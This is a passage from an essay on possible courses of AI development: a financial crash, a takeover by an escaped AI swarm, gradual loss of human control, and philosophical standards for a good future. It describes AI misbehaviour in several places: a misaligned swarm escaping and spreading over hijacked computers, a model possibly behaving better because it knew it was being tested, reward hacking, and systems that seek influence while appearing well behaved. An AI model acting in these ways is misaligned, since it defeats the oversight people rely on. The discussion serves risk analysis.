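In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. The technology worked and demand was growing quickly, but not quickly enough to repay the loans.

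Global Crossing, which built a fibre network linking several continents, reached a market value of about $47 billion in 1999, though it had never had a profitable year. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million, and the original shareholders got nothing. The cables stayed in place, however, and internet traffic grew throughout the crash. Companies that later built video and cloud computing businesses benefited from capacity that others had paid for.

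An AI crash could follow the same course, with two differences. Buried fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years and use a lot of electricity, so buyers of bankrupt data centres would get less for their money. But the algorithms would still be available, and if the cost of reaching a given level of performance kept falling at even half the current rate, companies could do a great deal of research on old chips.

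A crash would probably pause the race and change who leads it. Alphabet could keep funding Google DeepMind from its advertising profits, while developers that depend on new investment might have to merge or sell themselves. The path would still be stable in the sense that it returned to its old direction after a large disturbance, though perhaps some years later and with fewer frontier developers. The pause would not necessarily make AI safer, because a company struggling to survive may cut safety research before it cuts anything that customers pay for.

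### A disaster large enough to stop development

AI development could hit the third wall even if technical progress and finances hold up. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that a swarm more capable than OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Amodei is worried about what such a swarm would be able to do, but gives no probability of a takeover. The damage would also depend on the swarm being as badly aligned as OpenAI's was, escaping, and holding off defenders.

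By next summer, AI models much stronger than today's freely available ones could plausibly attack many kinds of software at once. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each without human help. It studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, and worked out how to attack the unrepaired version.

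This is still far from compromising the entire internet. The test took place offline, the attack let an intruder read files when a user visited a prepared web page, and the researchers could not repeat it with Chrome. A persistent botnet would also have to survive while companies and governments used their own AI to find and remove it. Stewart links to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Claude Fable 5 came out in June. Those data are somewhat reassuring about ordinary crime, but less informative about a single event that has never happened before.

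It is harder to judge whether a future swarm would be as badly aligned. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four of its recent models, the larger ones did better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). If that pattern holds, a more capable swarm might also be better behaved, contrary to what Amodei assumes. But 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so its score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Anthropic also trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to cheat. A seriously damaging attack by an AI swarm in 2027 therefore seems possible enough to prepare for, while a takeover of the whole internet looks like the extreme case.

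What happened next would depend mainly on whether people could recover. After a survivable disaster, governments might order all frontier developers to stop, customers might switch off their agents, and investors might leave, so that the first loop failed along with the second. That would be a far harder stop than OpenAI's eleven-day pause. But if only one country stopped, developers elsewhere would take the lead, and if the public blamed only one company, its rivals might be back at full speed within months. A halt could also come too late to help. Developers can shut down their own data centres, but a swarm that had already copied itself onto hijacked computers around the world would keep running. If people never regained control of it, nobody would be able to resume the race.

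## Gradual adjustment, gradual loss of control and sudden catastrophe compared

The current path could also end without a sudden catastrophe. People might correct it in steps as problems appear, or they might gradually lose influence over society, with no sudden crisis to make them notice. Which of these happens depends largely on how quickly people respond to harm compared with how quickly AI develops and spreads.

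### How far AI gets before a correction

Correcting a harm takes four steps. Somebody notices it, experts work out the cause, enough people agree on a remedy, and someone carries it out. AI keeps developing in the meantime, so a simple rule gives the overshoot:

distance travelled before correction = speed × response time

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a response takes two years, AI gains 28 points before the correction takes effect. At double the speed it gains 56. For comparison, only five points separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2. (This is an illustration. The two years are an assumption, and index points do not measure danger.)

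If progress speeds up during the response, the overshoot grows further. Progress of 14 points in the first year and 28 in the second would produce an overshoot of 42 points.

The slowest step in responding to a harm offers the most time to save. Suppose people need three months to notice a harm, six to understand it, twelve to agree on a remedy and three to carry it out. Halving the time to agree would save six months, while halving the time to notice would save one and a half.

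### The emergency PHP fixes

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In 2024, a developer fixing a different bug found signs that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says the security team developed several possible fixes, each with drawbacks such as breaking other software. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

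On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack that let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The PHP Foundation made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October, but word leaked two days early. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that the fix was released at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak.

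The response took 71 days from the working attack, or about two years from the first signs. At its usual rate, the capability index would rise by less than three points in 71 days. The team lost most of the two years before anyone had shown how serious the fault was.

The last ten weeks went quickly for several reasons. A working attack ended the argument about whether the danger was real, and the team had been studying possible fixes since 2024. The foundation could pay several people to work on the problem full time, and it could privately warn the largest web hosts before the public release.

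Even so, the fix came after the first attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. A release also protects only those who install it. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update. Four weeks later, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

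The expected wave of mass break-ins did not follow the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to the private warnings but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers were still vulnerable at the end of October.

### The switch to new cryptography

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography. Each company found such weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to move their own systems to newer standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

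Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had also urged operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). They already faced a deadline of 1 January for the switch.

A faster switch is possible because people had already prepared for a different threat, quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's cryptography. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. These use different mathematics, which the new findings do not affect, so Anthropic and OpenAI can plan to switch to them within about seven months. Without these standards, people would have had to start looking for replacements after the discovery.

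The response is far from complete, and some of the harm may be permanent. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. New cryptography cannot protect messages they have already copied. Some equipment organisations buy today may also be impossible to secure later.

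Both cases were unusually favourable because experts could check the flaws for themselves and almost everyone except attackers wanted to repair them. A slowdown in AI development is harder to agree on, because people dispute the size of the danger and the companies that would have to slow down profit from going fast.

### The case for gradual adjustment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time to adjust. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, summarises their reasoning. Companies have to reorganise their work before they get the full benefit of a new technology, and this reorganisation took decades with electricity and the internet. A more capable model also does not automatically have more power, because its power depends on what people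 and institutions allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

If they are right, the speed in the overshoot rule should be the speed of adoption, at least for harms from widespread use. A two-year response would take up one-fifteenth of a thirty-year transition, but half of a four-year one.

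Slow adoption still looks plausible in ordinary workplaces, given how the models performed in Epoch AI's office trial. But some users can adopt new models quickly. Anthropic handed much of its research to Claude within months, and criminals can use a model for cyberattacks without reorganising a company first. The argument from slow adoption is therefore much stronger for hospitals and schools than for AI research and cyberattacks, where a disaster could develop fastest.

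Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their claim. In a late 2025 joint essay with *AI 2027* authors, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed strong general AI in the near future. In the May debate, Kapoor and Lifland had already agreed that governments should make models' capabilities more transparent and prepare for disruptions such as sudden job losses. But Kapoor expects many jobs to then turn into monitoring and checking AI, while Lifland thinks AI will soon do that better than people too.

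A more ambitious case for gradual adjustment is that AI could help people respond faster. Many agreements that would benefit everyone are never made because it takes too much time and money to find the right parties, establish the facts, negotiate terms and check that everyone complies. If AI made these steps quick and cheap, groups could agree sooner on rules and shared defences, such as more secure software or early detection of new diseases. This case depends on AI improving and spreading quickly but without a sudden leap, and on no company or country dominating the others for at least several more years. It also fails if attacking is so much cheaper than defending that no group can afford to protect itself.

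The PHP case partly supports it. AI helped researchers find flaws and helped the security team check reports. But since July the team has also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, compared with 15 vulnerabilities it published. People still made every decision and worked on every fix, so AI has so far sped up noticing problems more than acting on them.

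### How people could lose control without a takeover

A slow transition gives people time to respond, but it can also take away their power to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises, each open to objections:

1. *Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees it.* States have committed genocide, and markets have traded in human beings. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but note that even the worst regimes depended on people, who kept some influence over them.
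2. *People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their work.* Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.
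3. *If AI replaces human work, people lose both kinds of influence.* Wages have made up about 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century. Without them, people can no longer strike and have less to spend. Governments could replace the income by taxing AI companies or giving everyone shares in them, and if Kapoor is right about jobs, people will keep much of their work anyway.
4. *Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI makes that behaviour more effective.* A company that profits from addictive products could make them more addictive. Regulators and customers can use AI too, so the premise holds only if AI helps those who cause harm more than those who prevent it.
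5. *Loss of influence in one system spreads to the others.* Companies can use their profits to change laws and public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports citizens who no longer work, they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.
6. *If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.* Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land and energy. The first need not lead to the second, though people without a say could do little to prevent it.

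The fifth premise draws the most general objection. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and the groups that profit from them. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse the course, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI alone could cause social upheaval before anyone builds it.

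Jedlička is probably right that many people would resist, but they might not succeed. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and protests work only while the police might refuse to stop them or the government fears losing support. People therefore have to respond before AI replaces them in these roles. The overshoot rule applies here too, since people who notice the problem only once most of the work is gone will have fewer ways to correct it than they had when it began.

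Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What Failure Looks Like* gives one reason people might be slow to notice that they are losing control. It is easier to train AI to improve what people can measure than what they care about. An AI system that advises the police might reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. As AI takes over more decisions, the official figures improve, and people gradually lose the ability to check them against reality.

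Christiano's post also describes a faster failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. They would behave well while people could still correct them. If a war or natural disaster then disrupted human oversight, many systems might fail at once.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses, which weaken society until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse.

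Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can withstand a shock of size 10. Each year, small harms from AI lower that limit by 1, and repairs raise it by 0.5. After twelve years the limit is 4, and a shock of size 5 is fatal. An investigator who looked only at the last day would blame the shock, although the same shock would have done little lasting damage twelve years earlier.

This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may keep growing and nothing has to collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two ideas. It defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, but its example is an economy in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The distinction matters because better backups and stronger banks would help a society survive a shock,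 but would not give people back their influence.

### Three courses side by side

| | Gradual adjustment | Gradual loss of control | Sudden catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Repeated harms with causes that people can trace | Many weak signs, often during an economic boom | Perhaps some near misses, perhaps nothing |
| Reversibility | People can undo most mistakes, at a cost | Easy at first, then harder as people lose bargaining power | Little or none in the worst cases |
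| Who can act | Legislatures, courts, companies and customers | Almost everyone early on, though those who act alone may lose out | Developers, security teams and governments, within hours or days |
| What survives | Institutions that people can change again | Perhaps wealth, elections and courts, but with little human influence over them | Anything from a damaged society to nobody |

Gradual adjustment and the early stages of gradual loss of control may look alike to people living through them. In both, the economy grows, AI takes over more work and governments pass new rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would help, but people can delegate a lot and still be able to take the work back. A better sign is whether they ever do take it back. For example, a city that uses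 AI to run its benefits office could have staff do the work without AI for one week each year. This would show whether the city can still take the work back, which it might otherwise wrongly assume.

Competition makes such exercises hard to sustain. A company that pays every year to preserve human skills it rarely uses has higher costs than rivals that don't. The same pressure that keeps developers racing could therefore turn gradual adjustment into gradual loss of control without anyone choosing it.

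### Would a limited disaster help?

Some people hope that a survivable disaster would frighten everyone enough to bring about the reforms that arguments have not.

Shocks can change policy quickly. Most Americans took little notice when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but many suddenly felt exposed when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Congress passed a large education programme within a year, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had at least tripled. But the United States responded by racing harder, and it could do the same with AI after a disaster that people blamed on a Chinese model, or a sign that China was ahead.

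People can also miss a warning completely. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but new instructions had not reached them eighteen months later, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. This limited disaster led the industry to set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. The near miss at Davis-Besse had not brought reform, though it could have taught the same lesson with far less damage.

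In 2026, AI developers responded to warnings quickly but made only modest changes. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor the White House accord set a lasting limit on how fast developers could advance AI.

A response that works can make the warning look exaggerated. In October, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites while operators rushed to update PHP. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Nobody can observe how many break-ins the rush prevented, so handling this warning well may lead people to take the next one less seriously.

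Some harms may never cause clear alarm. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a fictional America in early 2027 where unemployment has reached 6 percent, high enough to ruin many lives but too low to make politicians act. The scenario shows how a harm could grow for years while staying below the level that prompts a response, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

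Whether a limited disaster would reduce the total danger depends on what people do afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a later catastrophe is 20 percent. After a limited disaster, there is a 40 percent chance of reforms that halve this risk, a 30 percent chance of a faster race that raises it to 30 percent, and a 30 percent chance that nothing changes. The average risk is then:

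0.4 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 19%

That is almost no improvement, and it doesn't count the people harmed in the disaster itself. If governments had a tested remedy ready, the chance of reform might rise to 70 percent and the chance of a faster race might fall to 10 percent, which would bring the average risk to 14 percent. The cryptography case suggests that such preparation is worthwhile even when nobody knows which emergency will come, since the new standards were meant to protect against quantum computers and proved useful against a discovery made with AI.

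## What counts as a good future, and as being on the way to one

Almost anyone would call cutting the risk of catastrophe from 19 to 14 percent an improvement, but it doesn't determine what kind of world people will live in if catastrophe is avoided.

It helps to judge destinations and positions separately. A destination is a future that people end up in permanently, and we judge it by how valuable it would be. A position is where people stand now, and we judge it by the value of the futures they are likely to reach from there. A pleasant society can be in a poor position. During a gradual loss of control, for example, people might enjoy years of rising wealth while losing the means to correct later problems. People in a country that has just ended a civil war may be poor and grieving but in a good position, because the former enemies are writing a constitution they can all accept.

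### Four standards

Anyone who wants to judge a path can choose among at least four standards:

- *Aim at a described ideal.* Work out what the best society would look like, and judge each step by whether it leads there.
- *Fix the worst present problems one at a time.* The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly called it protopianism.
- *Minimise the chance of existential catastrophe.* The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this rule *maxipok*, because it tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome".
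- *Reach a state from which good futures are likely.* The philosopher William MacAskill calls such a state a *viatopia*.

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, rejects visions of an ideal society because people since Plato's *Republic* have confidently designed perfect societies that their descendants found appalling. There is little reason to expect today's designs to fare better.

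Piecemeal repair has a better record, and the emergency PHP fix is a small example. But if every step has to be an improvement, the method can miss a better outcome that requires things to get worse first. It also gives little guidance when solving one problem makes another worse. Faster AI development might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to make AI safe, and people can't decide how fast to go just by resolving to fix the worst problem first.

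### Maxipok and the dispute over it

Bostrom's rule covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. If humanity survives, its future could be enormous, so even slightly reducing the chance of losing that future would be worth more than almost anything else a person could do for the world.

The rule is only as clear as the idea of a catastrophe, and Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers don't agree on exactly which events count as one. For example, readers could disagree about whether a future half as good as it could have been is an "OK outcome" or a drastic loss.

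MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, object that maxipok can recommend the worse of two options. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable from then on. If the future without that government is worth 1, the expected values are:

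Without a world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

With a world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Someone following maxipok would choose the world government and gain 0.01 from the lower risk but lose 0.05 from the worse future. But if the terrorists posed a risk above 5 percent, the world government would be the better choice.

Maxipok would avoid this problem if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this and reject each of them:

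- *Any decent civilisation might drift towards the best form of society, as a planet pulls in nearby objects.* But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or take care never to find out.
- *Value might have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it.* But suffering seems to have no such limit, so futures could still range from very good to far worse than extinction.
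- *The best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that only a future devoted to them counts for much.* But different groups could divide the resources, with some using them well and others badly, and the total could then fall anywhere in between.

These replies refute maxipok as an exact law, but Bostrom proposed it as a rule of thumb. A defender can add that the worst permanent institutions would destroy so much value that they count as existential catastrophes anyway. Maxipok also has a political advantage, since the United States and China don't need to share an idea of the good society to agree that neither wants to go extinct. That makes it a sensible basis for a first agreement between rivals, but it gives them no reason to prefer one future in which they survive over another.

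### Survival multiplied by value

In a series of essays, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts both concerns into one formula:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if people survive

Survival here means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else that would leave the future with almost no value. The second factor is a percentage of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, has survival at 80 percent and value at 10 percent:

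| | Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 percent would therefore do as much good as removing every threat to survival. Either would add 2 percentage points, while making the future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much.

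These figures measure the possible gains but not how hard they are to achieve. People have a fairly good idea of how to reduce some extinction risks, but a much weaker idea of how to improve the distant future. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting estimates of both value and survival. Someone who expects surviving civilisations to achieve 90 percent of what is possible should put survival first, because certain survival would then add 18 percentage points and a perfect future only 8. Lifland guessed that an all-out AI race would leave a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If surviving civilisations still achieved 10 percent of what is possible, the expected value would be 2.5 percent, and the value of the future given survival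 would have to quadruple to do as much good as certain survival.

The two factors are also linked. A world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Making survival certain might therefore raise the expected value to somewhat less than 10 percent.

### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

Much of this argument rests on the figure of 10 percent, which has a precise and rather startling meaning. A future is worth 10 percent if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. An 11 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guarantee of the ordinary surviving one. (It would not follow that anyone may take the gamble, since it could still be wrong to risk other people's lives.)

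In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and a restored natural world. They argue that even this society could miss most of what was possible because of a single flaw, perhaps one its members never notice. It might treat conscious digital beings as property. It might pursue pleasure when friendship and knowledge matter more, or the reverse. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparably bad, and many of their members saw nothing wrong.

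One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several features rather than their average. Suppose there are five features, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only 0.066. If all five scores are random, the expected product is about 3 percent of the maximum, and even a future that is better than three-quarters of the others reaches only 3.4 percent.

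A critic can object to multiplying the features together. In a free and thoughtful society, people who get one question right may be more likely to get the others right, and strength in one area may partly make up for weakness in another. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because no score falls below zero.

Another premise is that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On that view, a splendid civilisation that fills only our galaxy achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, since some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who thinks a flourishing solar system already contains most of the value worth having will count many more futures as close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a ceiling on value has its own problems. If good and bad things count separately, one star system's worth of bad things can make a civilisation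 spread across 10²² stars fall short. If they count together, a tiny change in the balance between good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

Some moral views also hold that certain futures can't be compared, so on those views there is no percentage to multiply. *No Easy Eutopia* assumes that nobody makes a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about. People might make that effort, although another essay in the series argues that they are unlikely to agree on the right answer.

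These doubts undermine the exact figure of 10 percent, but not the weaker claim that futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value and that a comfortable society may be doing something terrible without knowing it. That claim is enough to make the quality of the future a separate question from survival.

### Viatopia and its marks

A teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill proposes that humanity approach its future the same way, by aiming for a viatopia instead of a final destination. A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, another edition of his essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.

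This threshold is demanding. A society with an 80 percent chance of survival, and a future 10 percent as good as possible if it survives, reaches 8 percent, and certain survival would raise that only to 10. A society with less than an even chance of survival cannot qualify, however good its future might be. Lifland's guesses therefore rule out an all-out race. Plan A, with a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover, would qualify only if the futures that followed were on average at least about 70 percent as good as possible.

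Nobody can measure expected value on this scale directly, so people need signs they can observe. MacAskill suggests four:

1. *Catastrophic risk is very low.* People then have time to discover and correct their other mistakes.
2. *Many moral views can flourish.* If most people are wrong about something important, somebody is probably living by a better idea and can argue for it.
3. *Many futures remain open.* People can still act on what they learn.
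4. *People make major decisions reflectively.* Evidence and argument settle the biggest questions, not force or haste.

The 2026 essay adds things that would be useful whatever a society later chooses to pursue, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid wars. It also adds enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Forethought calls the list provisional, and its items are better read as evidence than as a definition.

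### Three hard cases

Three imaginary societies show how far the marks can be trusted:

| | Low risk | Many moral views | Open options | Reflective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe, pluralist society that never decides anything | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unused | Reflection without decisions |
| A wise autocracy | While the ruler is wise | If the ruler allows them | For the ruler | By one person |
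| A free society in which competition forces every choice | Uncertain | At first | On paper | No |

The undecided society looks excellent on almost every mark, but its future will be whatever happens by default. Someone who thinks a peaceful, diverse society is already close to the best possible can accept that. If few possible futures are close to the best, the society will probably miss them and is not a viatopia. One reader suggests in a comment on the essay that a society should never give a final answer and always stay open to something better. This could work if people act on provisional answers. For example, a country can ban factory farming this year and still let the next generation reopen the question.

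The autocracy has the opposite problem, because it does badly on two marks but might still meet the definition. Suppose wise rule leads to a future worth 90 percent and unwise rule to one worth 10 percent. The autocracy is then a viatopia if the ruler and any successors are at least 50 percent likely to stay wise. Its subjects would find that hard to check, and if they guessed wrong they could not remove the ruler. Pluralism and open options protect against such a mistake. Some people would reject even a reliably wise autocrat. The definition allows for this because it counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so they can hold that no future a dictator imposes is near-best.

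In the competitive society, nobody forbids anything, but a company that keeps its human staff loses to one that doesn't, and a city that bans an addictive product loses business to its neighbour. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview of proposals of this kind, warns that such selection could make everyone alike without any coercion. An option should therefore count as open only if people can take it without being driven out by competitors. Every AI developer is free to slow down today, but it is much less clear that one could slow down for a year and stay at the frontier.

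### Too vague, and not neutral?

The marks can conflict, and Forethought does not say how to weigh them. A world government, for example, might lower the risk of catastrophe while closing off other futures. *Mapping Positive Visions* adds that most positive visions describe where people end up but skip the transition, the dangerous years in which AI becomes powerful before the institutions to control it are ready.

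That criticism is fair, but a vague standard can still help us choose between some options. Suppose two slowdowns of equal length lower the risk equally, but a handful of executives decide when the first ends, while elected legislatures decide when the second ends after a public debate. The second does better on reflective decisions and probably on keeping options open. MacAskill's practical proposals, which serve the same goals, include preventing autocracy, making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing down the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

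The marks of being on the way to a good future also reflect a particular view of what is good. Someone certain that one faith is true may see no reason to want rival views to flourish, and an environmentalist might want humanity to permanently give up the option of settling other planets.

MacAskill's reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for goods that rational people want whatever else they want. People who disagree about almost everything can all want safety, knowledge and a fair chance to persuade the others. The standard offers much more to groups that might otherwise lose a struggle for power than to a group that already holds power and is sure it is right. It also isn't neutral, because it rests on the belief, though a reasonable one, that everyone is probably wrong about something important and that open argument tends to help.

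### The claims of people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, instead of never, lengthens the average life as long as the chance of failure x satisfies:

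(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, which brings the risk down to 19 percent. After that, another year of waiting would lose more expected life to deaths in the meantime than the added research would save. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only about eight months. The best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are young and comfortable.

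Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. The surgery comparison does leave out consent. Unlike a patient deciding on their own surgery, a few developers would be choosing for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a life of 1,400 years 35 times as much as one of 40, although few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them today. When Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

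Bostrom treats the calculation as only part of the answer. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, but that their interests should be considered alongside other moral concerns. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

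The objection points to a gap in the viatopian standard. If the future could contain trillions of people, the fate of those alive today barely affects its expected value. MacAskill says special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. But by Bostrom's numbers, a dying patient may have good reason to accept a higher risk of extinction for an earlier cure. A standard for judging the path therefore has to include the claims of living people separately.

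The two sets of claims need not always conflict. Bostrom finds that effective treatments for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could make much longer waits worthwhile. Using today's AI for medical research would then help the people whom a delay would harm most and make the delay easier to justify.

### The cost of keeping options open

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better knowledge. A society might have to choose permanently between two constitutions. One leads to a future worth 100 and the other to a future worth 20, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing today is worth 60 on average. If ten years of study would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 80 percent, waiting is worth 84.

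Waiting may be dangerous, however. If there is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in each year before the choice, the value of waiting falls to 76, which is still better than choosing now. Waiting and choosing now are equally good at a risk of about 3.3 percent a year. At 4 percent, the value of waiting falls to 56, and the society should choose at once. If the study leaves people no wiser, waiting gains nothing at any level of risk. Keeping options open is therefore worth most to a society that is already fairly safe and good at learning.

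Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could also become a permanent ban. Each time the agreed date arrived, people might decide that it was too soon to proceed. Most of the people deciding would be neither old nor sick, so they would have little to lose by waiting again. He adds that the institutions enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and pausing just before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This assumes that developers could still stop then, which is doubtful if they are racing.

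MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them. Governments would have to justify a pause on these terms again at each renewal, so it would be less likely to become permanent by accident. It would also be easier to end, because opponents would need to block only one renewal.

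## Whether unrestrained competition can end in a good and lasting state

If governments let every pause lapse and nobody restrained the race afterwards, competition would decide what kind of world followed, much as it did when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers had been. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses this history to explain an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

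### The selection argument

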